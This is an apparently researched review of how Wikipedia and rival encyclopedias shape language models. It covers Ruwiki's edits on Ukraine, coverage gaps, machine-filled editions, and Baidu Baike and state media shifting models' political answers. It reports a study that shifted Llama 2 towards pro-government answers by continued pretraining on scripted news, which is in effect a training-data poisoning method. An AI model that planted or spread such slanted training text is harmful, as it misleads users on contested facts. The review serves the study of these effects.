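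According to one of the encyclopedia's founders, anyone who edited for a month in the early days became an administrator, and anyone who edited for two became a bureaucrat. As a result, no clique controlled appointments. An editor recalled that liberals and right-wingers were split about "50-50", so either side could step in when the other went too far.

It also had formal rules for electing administrators and removing those who abused the position. Only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote, which made it harder to win elections with sockpuppets. Serbian volunteers also had a legally registered association, Wikimedia Serbia. It didn't decide what articles said, but its work brought in new people and drew outside attention, so a takeover would have been harder to hide.

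The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two editions and on people's memories of events up to 18 years earlier. Much of the evidence about early openness comes from a founder of the edition that did well. The Serbian edition also had more speakers and far more active editors (an average of 318 a month since 2016, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition), which might have protected it anyway. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge the difference in size, but argue that the Croatian administrators widened the gap by driving people away.

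Other editions besides Croatian Wikipedia may have been captured. Kharazian and colleagues point to complaints about the Azerbaijani edition, where a few people reportedly made decisions in private WhatsApp and Facebook groups, administrators abused their blocking powers, and articles on the Armenian genocide were revised to suit a nationalist account. A discussion on Meta-Wiki ended in 2019 with one administrator's removal. People have reported similar problems in the Japanese, Chechen and Hindi editions.

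### What Ruwiki changed

A group that can't take over an edition can copy it instead, which Wikipedia's licence permits. Vladimir Medeyko, a former director of Wikimedia Russia, did this openly in 2023 when he launched Ruwiki to comply with Russian law. Baidu Baike censors articles that it built up itself, but Ruwiki started as a copy, so researchers could compare it with the original page by page and see what the new editors had changed.

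Trokhymovych and colleagues compared 1,925,452 Russian Wikipedia articles with their copies on Ruwiki, using data from May to September 2023. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, and left 97.33% untouched. The other 0.92% were missing or inaccessible. About 18,500 of the changed articles had edits to the text itself, while the rest differed in things like references, images or formatting.

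The pages that Ruwiki changed were popular, accounting for 14.2% of page views on the Russian Wikipedia. Editors there had reverted edits to these pages almost twice as often as edits to the pages that Ruwiki copied unaltered.

To find out what the changes were about, the researchers had a language model summarise each one in up to 40 words, grouped similar summaries, and then had the model correct the grouping.

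| Subject of the change | Share of classified changes |
|---|---|
| Territory, mostly moving occupied places from Ukraine to Russia | 24.19% |
| Updates to templates and other metadata | 18.24% |
| Cultural metadata, including age labels | 11.77% |
| Terms for the war in Ukraine | 11.24% |
| Removal of notices asking editors to take care | 10.37% |
| Sanctions | 8.23% |
| Russian legal information on medicines | 5.32% |
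| LGBT rights and history | 0.48% |
| Other | 10.16% |

About 44% of Ruwiki's changes concerned territory, war terms or sanctions. Editors often changed "Donetsk Oblast" to "Donetsk People's Republic", the name used by the Russian-backed authorities, and removed words such as "invasion" and "war". They also removed links to Ukrainian government sites and added Russian ones. Much of the remainder was housekeeping, so not all 33,664 changes were propaganda. The study excluded articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch and covered only the site's first few months.

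Ruwiki's editors made 53% of their edits during office hours (weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC), compared with 40% on the Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that many of Ruwiki's editors may be paid staff, but note that the Russian Wikipedia's volunteers may also be spread over more time zones.

The overall figure of 1.75% is a misleading guide to the effect on a model, as is Wikipedia's share of all training text. Ruwiki's editors had changed 77.5% of articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia. A model trained on Ruwiki would learn the same chemistry and football as one trained on the Russian Wikipedia, but a different account of who governs Donetsk. Medeyko has announced a plan to use the site to train language models.

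Other developers could pick up Ruwiki pages by accident through a web crawl, although Wikimedia's snapshots don't include them. If a developer followed Olmo 3's practice of keeping only the newest of several nearly identical pages, a Ruwiki article with a few words changed could replace the Wikipedia article it came from.

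## What do the encyclopedias leave out, and what follows for models?

Ruwiki's editors altered an existing account, but most of what Wikipedia lacks is missing because no volunteer ever wrote it. When some people, places or subjects regularly get fewer or thinner articles than others, the shortage is called a coverage gap.

### How big the gaps are

On 20 June 2026, 20.38% of biographies on English Wikipedia were about women (about 435,000 of 2.14 million), according to WikiProject Women in Red, the volunteer group that writes many of them. Smith, in *Celebrating a Milestone*, puts the share at 15.5% when the group started in 2015 and at just over 20% in December 2024.

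These last two counts give a rough idea of the current pace. Between them, English Wikipedia gained about 95,000 biographies, and some 27,000 of those, or 28%, were about women. At that rate the share would take about 45 years to reach 25%, and it could never rise above 28%. (The counts came from different tools, so all of this is approximate.)

The right share of women's biographies is unclear, because most generals, bishops and members of parliament in history were men, so even a complete encyclopedia would have more biographies of men. Comparisons within one profession are fairer. Earlier studies of sociology, economics and physics found that male academics were roughly twice as likely as female ones to have a biography, according to PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*.

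The editors are mostly men too. Wikimedia Norge's *Gender gap* puts women at less than 15% of editors worldwide. Baker and colleagues studied the most active editors in a sample of articles, and 14.2% of their 800 observations were of people who publicly identified as female. Among observations with a known location, 67.9% were of editors in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. One busy editor can count several times in these observations, and many people don't state their gender.

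The gap between languages is much larger.

| Edition | Native speakers | Articles | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 390 million | 7,274,229 | 252,465 |
| Hindi | 350 million | 172,538 | 818 |
| Hausa | 54 million | 122,404 | 273 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 15,753 | 71 |
| Burmese | 33 million | 113,672 | 240 |
| Waray | 3.6 million | 1,267,000 | 80 |

Hindi has nearly as many native speakers as English, but its Wikipedia has about 1/42 as many articles. Waray, a language of the Philippines, has a large Wikipedia, but a computer program wrote most of its articles.

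Gaps in coverage between countries partly follow from gaps between language editions. Creanga and colleagues cite research showing that each edition gives disproportionate space to the part of the world where its language is spoken, and a study of 40 editions which found that knowledge was rarely shared by several of them. A country whose people mostly speak a language whose edition has 71 active users therefore depends on what foreigners choose to write about it.

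An article can also exist but contain almost nothing. In the edition in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different communities each consist of the same sentence, which places the community in the Zabzugu district. A count of articles per country would include all 48 in Ghana's total.

### Why the articles are missing

Volunteers choose their own subjects, so the encyclopedia reflects what a fairly narrow group of people know and care about. More volunteers from other places would broaden its coverage, but they might not improve the editions in their own languages. An engineer in Delhi who writes well in English, for example, may prefer to edit the English edition because it has more readers.

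Wikipedia's notability requirement, which calls for independent published coverage, is a separate obstacle. ThePrint's *Wikipedia’s gender gap is reversing* (2026) describes the case of the physicist Donna Strickland, who had no page until she won the Nobel Prize. A reviewer had rejected a draft submitted a few months earlier because its sources didn't show that she met the requirement.

The sources also have gaps, which editors can't repair. *Who gets written about?* (2026), by Notabilias, a company that offers assessments of notability, gives the example of the Black women mathematicians who calculated trajectories for NASA in the 1960s. National newspapers ignored them at the time, and journalists took an interest only after Margot Lee Shetterly's book about them came out in 2016. Because the notability rule depends on press coverage, it passes on whatever preferences the press had, even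 though, as Notabilias correctly argues, gender is not a criterion in the rule.

*Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026), a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany, reports that the number of a professor's publications and awards didn't predict whether they had a German Wikipedia biography. Press articles helped slightly. Professors who were active on social media or had large networks were more likely to have a biography, and those at universities of applied sciences had 82% lower odds than those at other universities. These are correlations, but they suggest that visibility matters more than productivity for getting a biography.

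### How an omission differs from a slant

The Romanian and Russian articles on Bessarabia differ sharply in what they say about the deportations that followed the Soviet takeover of 1940. In the scores that Creanga and colleagues collected for 2024, the Romanian article got 40 out of 100 for emphasis on the deportations, and the Russian article scored just above zero. The Russian article scored 40 for justifying the takeover.

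Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's Romanian and Russian training texts each contain 50 sentences beginning "In Bessarabia, the Soviet authorities". Fifteen of the Romanian sentences go on to mention deportations, and one of the Russian sentences does. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so training pulls the probability of mentioning deportations towards 30% in Romanian and 2% in Russian. Someone who asks the model in Russian what the authorities did would probably hear about land reform and new schools instead of deportations, in an answer that could be entirely true.

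If the Russian article had slanted its account, covering the deportations at length but calling them "resettlement", the model would still have learned that the authorities removed people from their homes, and other training texts would have used a harsher word for the same events. An omission contains no wording for other texts to contradict. But if Russian historians and newspapers write about the deportations, the model learns about them from those sources, and nothing in the encyclopedia contradicts them. So an omission does the most harm where the rest of the training text leaves the events out too.

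On some subjects, the rest of the training text comes entirely from outsiders. If nobody from a village has published anything about its yearly festival, a model may have only a missionary's report from 1890 and a travel blog to learn from. It then learns to describe the festival as a superstition or a tourist attraction, because it has no local account. Deliberate omissions can have the same effect, as when Baidu Baike leaves out dissidents.

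### Mentions and recall

The best-known evidence that models have more trouble recalling rarely mentioned facts comes from an older paper, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For thousands of trivia questions, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. The link is causal, because when the researchers deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model, it did worse on those questions.

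Each tenfold increase in documents was therefore worth about 10 percentage points, so a single new article matters most for obscure subjects.

BLOOM dates from 2022 and current models recall much more, so the percentages no longer apply. More exposure still helps. NVIDIA raised a 2026 model's factual accuracy by about 10 points by adding questions built from Wikipedia late in training. NVIDIA didn't vary the number of mentions fact by fact, so this shows only that a recent model could still improve a lot from material that is in an encyclopedia.

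Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, asked models multiple-choice questions about news from 2020 to 2024. Without an article to consult, GPT-4o mini got 66.67% right for 2024 and GPT-3.5 got 61.25%, and both did much better on the earlier years. They attribute the drop to events that the training data did not mention at all. Scores above 60% on such events mostly reflect how easy the questions were to guess, and when a model guesses well, its user cannot tell that it is guessing.

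### Do gaps change values as well as knowledge?

If the biographies a model is trained on cover four men for every woman, it will tend to list men when asked for ten notable physicists. A gap in knowledge can therefore affect whom the model includes in its answers when nobody asks about the missing people specifically. There is little better evidence for this than this kind of reasoning.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared GPT-4o's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in each country, across 21 country-language pairs. The amount of online material in a language accounted for 44% of the variation in how well GPT-4o matched the survey, and 72% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Online material can be extremely scarce even for a widely spoken language. Hausa has 54 million native speakers, but only about 0.0001%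 of websites use it.

That study measures whether a model can represent what people in a country believe, not what the model itself favours. Languages with little online text also tend to be spoken in poorer countries whose values are further from those of the United States, so missing text may not fully explain the errors. The study's measure of online text covers the web in general, so it does not isolate the effect of an encyclopedia.

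Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, counted the cited research that a developer using only English Wikipedia would miss. Of the more than 5.4 million research articles that the 36 editions cite, 2.3 million don't appear in English Wikipedia. Taylor concludes that relying on English alone risks encoding an "anglocentric bias". That risk applies to a model like Olmo 3, whose encyclopedia set has only English and Simple English text. But Taylor tested no models, and two editions can cite different papers to support the same statement.

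None of these studies compared the values of two models that differed only in whether their training text included the missing articles.

### Editions that machines filled

Small editions have tried to close the gap with software, which went badly for the Greenlandic Wikipedia. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users contributed in two decades. Other people filled the edition with machine translations, made at first with experimental Greenlandic translation software and later with tools such as Google Translate. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The only active administrator, who had academic training in the language, spent his time deleting nonsense. In September 2025 the committee that oversees language editions agreed to close the edition, citing the risk of harm to the language as one reason in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*.

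Because there is so little Greenlandic online, an encyclopedia would make up a large part of the next translation model's training data. If that model picks up its predecessor's mistakes from such text and somebody uses the model to write more articles, the mistakes spread.

Waray's million articles come from a different kind of program. Lsjbot, which the Swede Sverker Johansson wrote, takes names and numbers from databases and puts them into ready-made sentences. The results are usually grammatical but nearly identical. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, measured how common this is by giving every edition except English the sort of cleaning that developers normally reserve for web crawls. They removed characters that don't belong to a language's script, deleted exact copies, and then deleted articles that were too similar to another one. Their measure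 of similarity was

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where *A* and *B* are the sets of short pieces of text in the two articles. If each article has 20 pieces and they share 19, *J* is 19/21, or 0.90, which is over the limit of 0.85. If they share 18, *J* is 18/22, or 0.82, and both articles stay.

The cleaning removed 29.36% of all articles but only 11.68% of the characters, since most of the deleted articles were short. The last step alone removed 80% of the 6.1 million articles in Cebuano, another language of the Philippines, 58% of those in Vietnamese and 47% of those in Swedish. Removing exact copies alone cut almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles, and many of these copies consisted of one word, the Yorùbá for "Reference". Size was a poor guide to quality for small editions too, since 113 of the languages with the least data had editions in the best of the four quality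 classes.

Tatariya and colleagues then trained models on the raw and the cleaned editions. Models trained on cleaned text mostly did as well or better, and the gains were largest for the worst editions. Google apparently trained its influential multilingual BERT on raw text in several of the languages above, so part of its training data was template sentences.

This kind of cleaning detects only repetition and foreign scripts. It would have kept most of the Greenlandic nonsense, because each nonsensical article was different. Bad editions can also do damage indirectly. Developers have used Wikipedia to train the classifier that sorts Common Crawl by language, and earlier research cited by Tatariya and colleagues found that the Yorùbá and Twi editions lacked the accents that native speakers write. A classifier trained on such pages might recognise properly written Yorùbá less reliably, although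 Tatariya and colleagues didn't test this.

### When models' text comes back

English Wikipedia has enough editors to keep it from filling up with nonsense, but text written by models gets in there too. Huang and colleagues estimated how much by measuring changes in word frequency. For example, if GPT-4o mini doubles the frequency of "crucial" when it revises an article, then revising 1% of Wikipedia's text would make the word about 1% more common than its earlier trend predicts. Using many such words, they estimated that models had revised about 1% of the text in some categories of articles by 2025. The estimate depended on which words they chose, and it may include text by people who started to write like chatbots after reading a lot of their prose.

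Huang and colleagues then simulated what a larger influence would do to two tasks. The first was grading machine translation. A common benchmark, Flores, consists of sentences from English Wikipedia with human translations, and a system scores well if its output resembles those translations. They replaced the human translations with GPT-4o mini's and graded the systems again. In French, the score of Facebook's system rose from 87.04 to 96.75, while that of a rival from Helsinki rose from 88.39 to 89.40. The ranking reversed because the Facebook system's French was closer to GPT's, not because the system had improved.

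In the other simulation, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Flash revise news articles, which a model then looked up to answer questions. GPT's revisions made little difference to accuracy, but Gemini's clearly lowered it. One original article reported that President Macron of France had questioned how Ukrainians were supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revision merged this into a remark about statements by Macron and the United Kingdom, and the model using it gave Britain as the answer. Losing track of who said what is worrying for contested subjects, because attribution is often the only sign of a dispute that remains after extraction.

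Both simulations are extreme because they replaced or rewrote all the text rather than 1% of it. The news articles came from Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia. Revisions by the newer Gemini 3 lost less information. Huang and colleagues didn't train a model on the altered text, so they didn't test whether errors build up from one generation of models to the next.

### What gap-filling has changed

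The clearest success is among American biologists. In a study reviewed by Bayer and Czarking0, David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar checked which of the 5,825 tenured and tenure-track biology professors at the top US research universities had a Wikipedia biography. Until 2018, women were significantly less likely than men to have one. By 2024 they were 25% more likely, and their biographies tended to be longer. The German survey found a similar advantage for women in science and engineering, but no difference in other fields.

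Women in Red probably deserves much of the credit for the American result, because its members wrote 78 of the study's 163 women's biographies created since 2015. Women with biographies had fewer publications and shorter careers than the men, which suggests that editors now apply a lower standard to women in this field. Readers viewed the two groups' pages equally often after adjustment for rank and research output.

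Even so, a model trained on these pages would get more biographies of men than of women. Only 36% of the professors were women, so although they were 25% more likely to have a biography, they had about 41% of the biographies.

New articles on neglected subjects can still be hard to reach from the rest of the encyclopedia. Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time* describes research on edit-a-thons, events where people meet to write such articles. The new articles about women had fewer infoboxes, the summary panels that link to related pages, and a reader who followed links from a random page was much less likely to reach a female artist than a male one. Training text usually omits the links, but missing mentions still limit what a model can learn. If the article on an art movement never names a painter, the model can't learn from it that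 she belonged to the movement.

Campaigners keep starting projects, such as the Cambridge-linked one in *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia’s gender gap* (2026). Translating articles is faster but riskier than writing them from scratch. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports on OKA, an organisation that pays contractors, mostly in poorer countries, to translate articles between editions. Wikipedia's editors found that OKA told its contractors to paste the text into popular chatbots, and some of the translations contained invented material.

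In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned articles that language models generate or rewrite, but it still allows machine translation from other editions. Careful translation can give an edition thousands of accurate articles, but they keep the original editors' choice of facts and sources. An article about Ghana translated from English into Dagbani therefore adds to the article count without adding a local account.

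## Do models trained on politically different text judge politics differently?

Chinese speakers have two large online encyclopedias. Baidu Baike is open to readers in mainland China and has to follow the government's censorship rules. Chinese-language Wikipedia doesn't follow them, and China has blocked the whole edition since May 2015. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) used the two to test whether software that learns from politically different encyclopedias judges politics differently, and it remains the closest thing to a direct comparison.

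### Review before publication

Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register under their real names. For articles on national leaders, political figures and the military, it accepts only government outlets as sources, such as the Xinhua news agency and the *People's Daily*. An editor could carefully apply Wikipedia's due weight rule to those sources and still produce the government's account.

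Baidu Baike has no article on some subjects that Chinese Wikipedia covers, including the June Fourth Movement (the 1989 protests that the army crushed in Beijing) and Wu'erkaixi, one of the student leaders. When Yang and Roberts tried to create pages on these two subjects, the site automatically returned an error.

### Is "democracy" closer to "stability" or to "chaos"?

Yang and Roberts compared two sets of word embeddings, the kind of vectors Rozado later used for political names. Other researchers had already trained one set on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm, so differences between the sets should come almost entirely from the text.

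The researchers chose ten topics, including democracy, protest and the Communist Party, and collected related words for each. They then measured whether those words were closer to positive or negative words, using two lists. One list followed the Party's propaganda, which associates China's system with stability and prosperity, and Western democracy with chaos and decline. The other was a general Chinese dictionary of approving and disapproving words.

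The score of a target word *t* is its average cosine similarity to the positive words minus its average cosine similarity to the negative ones:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A}\cos(t,p)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\cos(t,q)$$

Here *A* is the set of positive words and *B* the set of negative ones. Suppose that in the Wikipedia embeddings "democracy" has a cosine of 0.30 with "stability", 0.20 with "prosperity", and 0.10 with both "chaos" and "decline". Its score is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. If the Baidu Baike embeddings give 0.20 and 0.10 for the positive words and 0.15 and 0.25 for the negative ones, the score is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, which means "democracy" is closer on average to the negative words than to the positive ones.

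To get an effect size for a whole topic, Yang and Roberts divided the difference between the two encyclopedias' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. If the democracy words scored 0.05 lower on average in Baidu Baike and the standard deviation was 0.10, the effect size would be −0.5. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Topic | Propaganda words | General words |
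|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action (protests, petitions, strikes) | −0.66 | −0.09* |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Leaders the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50* |

Negative numbers mean that Baidu Baike's text was less favourable than Wikipedia's, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant. Baidu Baike's text was moderately less favourable to democracy and much more favourable to the Party. It tied collective action more closely to disorder but was barely less favourable to it overall.

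Yang and Roberts ran the same comparison with embeddings from the *People's Daily*, the government's mouthpiece. The newspaper's scores relative to Wikipedia were −0.40 and −0.97 on democracy, and 1.39 and 1.22 on the Party. So Baidu Baike, which ordinary users edit, differed from Wikipedia on the Party about as much as the newspaper did.

The people the Party denounces are the exception. They looked worse in Baidu Baike on the propaganda list, as expected, but better on the general one. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about them to produce strong associations. Of the 18 people they checked, two thirds had more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Chinese Wikipedia was 16 times smaller. Sparse text may well be part of the explanation, but on its own it would normally push the difference towards zero, and here the difference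 clearly reversed. Perhaps an article that leaves out a dissident's arrest and trial also leaves out a lot of unpleasant words. The group also mixes fallen Party leaders, such as Mao's widow Jiang Qing, with dissidents such as Liu Xiaobo.

### The headline test

To see whether these associations change what software does, Yang and Roberts trained programs to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative. They kept the training headlines and human labels the same and varied only the embeddings, then tested the programs on more than 12,000 headlines containing the target words.

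Overall accuracy was nearly equal. With the best of three kinds of classifier, the Baidu Baike version got 82.84% right and the Wikipedia version 81.60%, and the gap was even smaller with the other two. A developer who chose by accuracy would have had a slight reason to prefer the censored encyclopedia, Baidu Baike.

The mistakes were different, though. In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers and a program with Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it positive, but the one with Baidu Baike's labelled it negative. The Wikipedia program mislabelled a headline asking whether freedom was to blame for the spread of cancel culture in the West. It labelled the headline positive, while the human readers and the Baidu Baike program labelled it negative. Programs that make opposite mistakes can still have similar accuracy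 scores, which is why the scores didn't show the political difference.

These effects were small and depended on the classifier. The gaps for freedom, democracy and collective action were largest with the simplest classifier and smallest with the most accurate one. When Yang and Roberts added neutral headlines, the most accurate classifier no longer showed a significant gap on any of those topics, or on elections. It still labelled headlines about the Party and its leaders more favourably with Baidu Baike's embeddings, so that finding is more robust.

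Yang and Roberts acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of censorship from the other differences between the two encyclopedias. Censorship affects who becomes an editor, what editors know, what they are willing to write and what reviewers reject. Nobody knows what Baidu Baike would look like without censorship. Chinese Wikipedia is the nearest substitute, but it has lost many mainland contributors because of the block, so its text presumably reflects the views of Taiwan, Hong Kong and the diaspora more than an uncensored mainland encyclopedia would.

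Even so, the study shows that two encyclopedias in one language, processed the same way, can give software different political associations. It doesn't show that a chatbot would inherit them, because the study used word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, and a chatbot learns from a far larger mixture of text.

### State media in the training text

Yang and Roberts later joined a larger team that studied chatbots and focused on news instead of encyclopedias. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang et al., Nature, May 2026) reports six studies. The team first searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training. They looked for wording from state-coordinated media, which meant news articles that the Party's Publicity Department had scripted and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the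 Party's official study app.

They compared documents by their sequences of five consecutive words and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two documents with 100 distinct sequences each would reach that threshold if they shared 20. That is far too much overlap for coincidence, but a match needn't be a complete copy.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, and the rate rose to 24% among documents that mentioned the Party's plenums. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the material had spread to other pages, so a developer who excluded official websites would miss it.

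The team's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, puts the 1.64% at about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia, which works out at roughly 0.04%. The researchers looked for state media's wording on any site but counted Wikipedia's pages only on Wikipedia itself, leaving out copies elsewhere. Comparing by website gives almost the same ratio, because government and court sites supplied 1.65% of the documents, though many of those pages may be routine notices. CulturaX consists entirely of web crawls, so a developer who added the Wikipedia snapshot and trained on it several times would narrow the gap.

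In the second study, Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases and checked whether the models completed them almost exactly. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for between 3% and 10% of the state media phrases, at least as often as for phrases from the general Chinese web. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it doesn't show that the models favour the views those phrases express.

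### Adding 6,400 documents

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed a model's training text. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, or general web pages from CulturaX. They then asked the models about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared the answers with those of a Llama 2 with instruction tuning but no extra pretraining.

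After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese, where 50% would mean no difference. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, which the researchers wrote for Good Authority, gives an example from a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version with extra training answered that it is not and called China's socialist system a form of democracy.

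Some of the shift came from training on more Chinese text of any kind, since all three kinds, including general web pages, made the answers more favourable to the government. But scripted news had the largest effect and general web pages the smallest, so the content mattered as well as the language.

The size of the effect is probably exaggerated because, as the researchers note, recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. In ordinary pretraining, the scripted articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Llama 2 was also easy to shift. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, the researchers picked it because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media.

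The extra training also changed answers in other languages, most of all where the writing systems overlap, as with traditional Chinese characters and Japanese. If encyclopedia text has the same effect, a slanted language edition could affect people who never ask a question in that language.

None of the three kinds of text was an encyclopedia. Scripted news repeats official phrases across many sites and judges openly, while even a censored encyclopedia article consists mostly of dates, places and careers. *Assert, don't describe* found that moral judgements in training text shift models more than plain descriptions do. If that holds here, Baidu Baike might have a weaker effect than the same amount of scripted news. Researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on Baidu Baike and another on Chinese Wikipedia, using articles on the same subjects, and compare their answers. This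 would cost far less than training a model from scratch.

### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues couldn't change the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in two languages. If Chinese training text contains more state media, answers in Chinese should be more favorable to the Chinese government.

Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language the question had been in, and they judged the Chinese one more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of cases. On questions unrelated to China, the result was no different from chance. With language models as judges, Osmonbekov reports, the Chinese answer was more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The researchers found the same tendency with questions that real users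 had typed.

All these models were obsolete by the time Nature published the paper, so the team reran the audits on models from early 2026. *Model Audit*, another page on their companion site, covers 828 questions about six countries. The nine models tested include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese.

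In the original experiment, the judges compared refusals with answers in the other language, and the refusals usually lost. In the rerun, the team dropped any question that a model had refused in either language, which removed 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. This keeps refusals from distorting the comparison, but the remaining questions may be the less sensitive ones.

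DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows how the method can mislead. It was the most pro-China of the nine models when the researchers compared their answers in the same language. Its Chinese answer still won only 59% of the time, which can look close to balanced, because its English answers were already so favourable to China that there was little room for a gap.

The pretraining experiment used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The audits show that the pattern persists in newer models, but they don't show that state media causes it there.

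### Could language alone explain it?

A model might be more positive in any language other than English, or more inclined to agree with whatever it reads. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, designed their questions to rule out both. They asked models whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, then asked again with "preserve" and "undermine" swapped. Averaging the two scores cancels out a tendency to agree with both versions but preserves a consistent opinion. A model that agrees both times scores +1 for the American position on the first version and −1 on the second, for an average of 0. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 on each, for an average of 1.

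On Guey and colleagues' scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), all 11 models shifted towards China in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average. The difference between Chinese and American developers' models was about as large, at 0.87. The average shift in Portuguese was 0.12, so most of the Mandarin shift is specific to Mandarin. Guey and colleagues describe this as an association because they didn't manipulate any training data.

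Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, kept the language the same and changed only the script. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use traditional ones, and a model receives the two as different tokens. When asked in simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a Muslim people in western China, ChatGPT described their festivals and farming and ended by mentioning some ethnic tension. When asked in traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

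They also trained a classifier to distinguish 587,819 Baidu Baike articles from Chinese Wikipedia articles, and it classified 99.98% of the held-out articles correctly. A score that high suggests it may have learned the sites' house styles as well as their politics. It did less well on news, but still grouped 93% of state media articles with Baidu Baike, the censored encyclopedia, and 87% of Chinese-language *New York Times* articles with Wikipedia.

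When questions were in Chinese, the classifier found that answers in simplified characters resembled the censored side significantly more often than answers in traditional characters for four of seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence of bias in all seven, but only by combining several tests. One of those tests was lenient because it counted a significant difference in refusals in either direction, and the models refused more often in traditional characters. The classifier result is more convincing. It means that some models' answers read more like Baidu Baike than like Wikipedia, though news sites under the same censorship could have produced the resemblance.

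A third possibility is that models take on the outlook of the people who usually write in a language, with or without censorship. *Red AI?* (Zhou and Zhang, 2023) found signs of this in early GPT models, which were less critical of China's problems when answering in Chinese and less critical of America's when answering in English. If so, the English answers in these audits aren't a neutral baseline, and part of the gap between the Chinese and English answers comes from how people write about China in English.

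In their last study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT and Claude models 6,051 questions about the politics of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language were more favourable to those in power than answers in English. The language made little difference in countries with a free press. National pride alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it should produce a gap in free countries too.

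The researchers say the comparison shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from free ones in many other ways, and some of their languages have little text online. A model that is weak in a language might give vaguer and politer answers in it, which a judge could mistake for approval. The pattern held when the team repeated the comparison with newer models.

### Could law or later training explain it?

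Chinese law is a strong alternative explanation for how Chinese models treat politics. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Some of the questions came from Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition. BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time when asked in Chinese, and DeepSeek about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

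Every model refused at least as often in Chinese as in English, but the language made much less difference than the developer's country. On less sensitive topics, the difference between Chinese and foreign models shrank. ChatGLM, released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time. Deliberate compliance would explain these results better than biased training text would, though Pan and Xu stress that their data can't prove the cause. A Chinese chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 protests is therefore poor evidence of what it learned from Baidu Baike.

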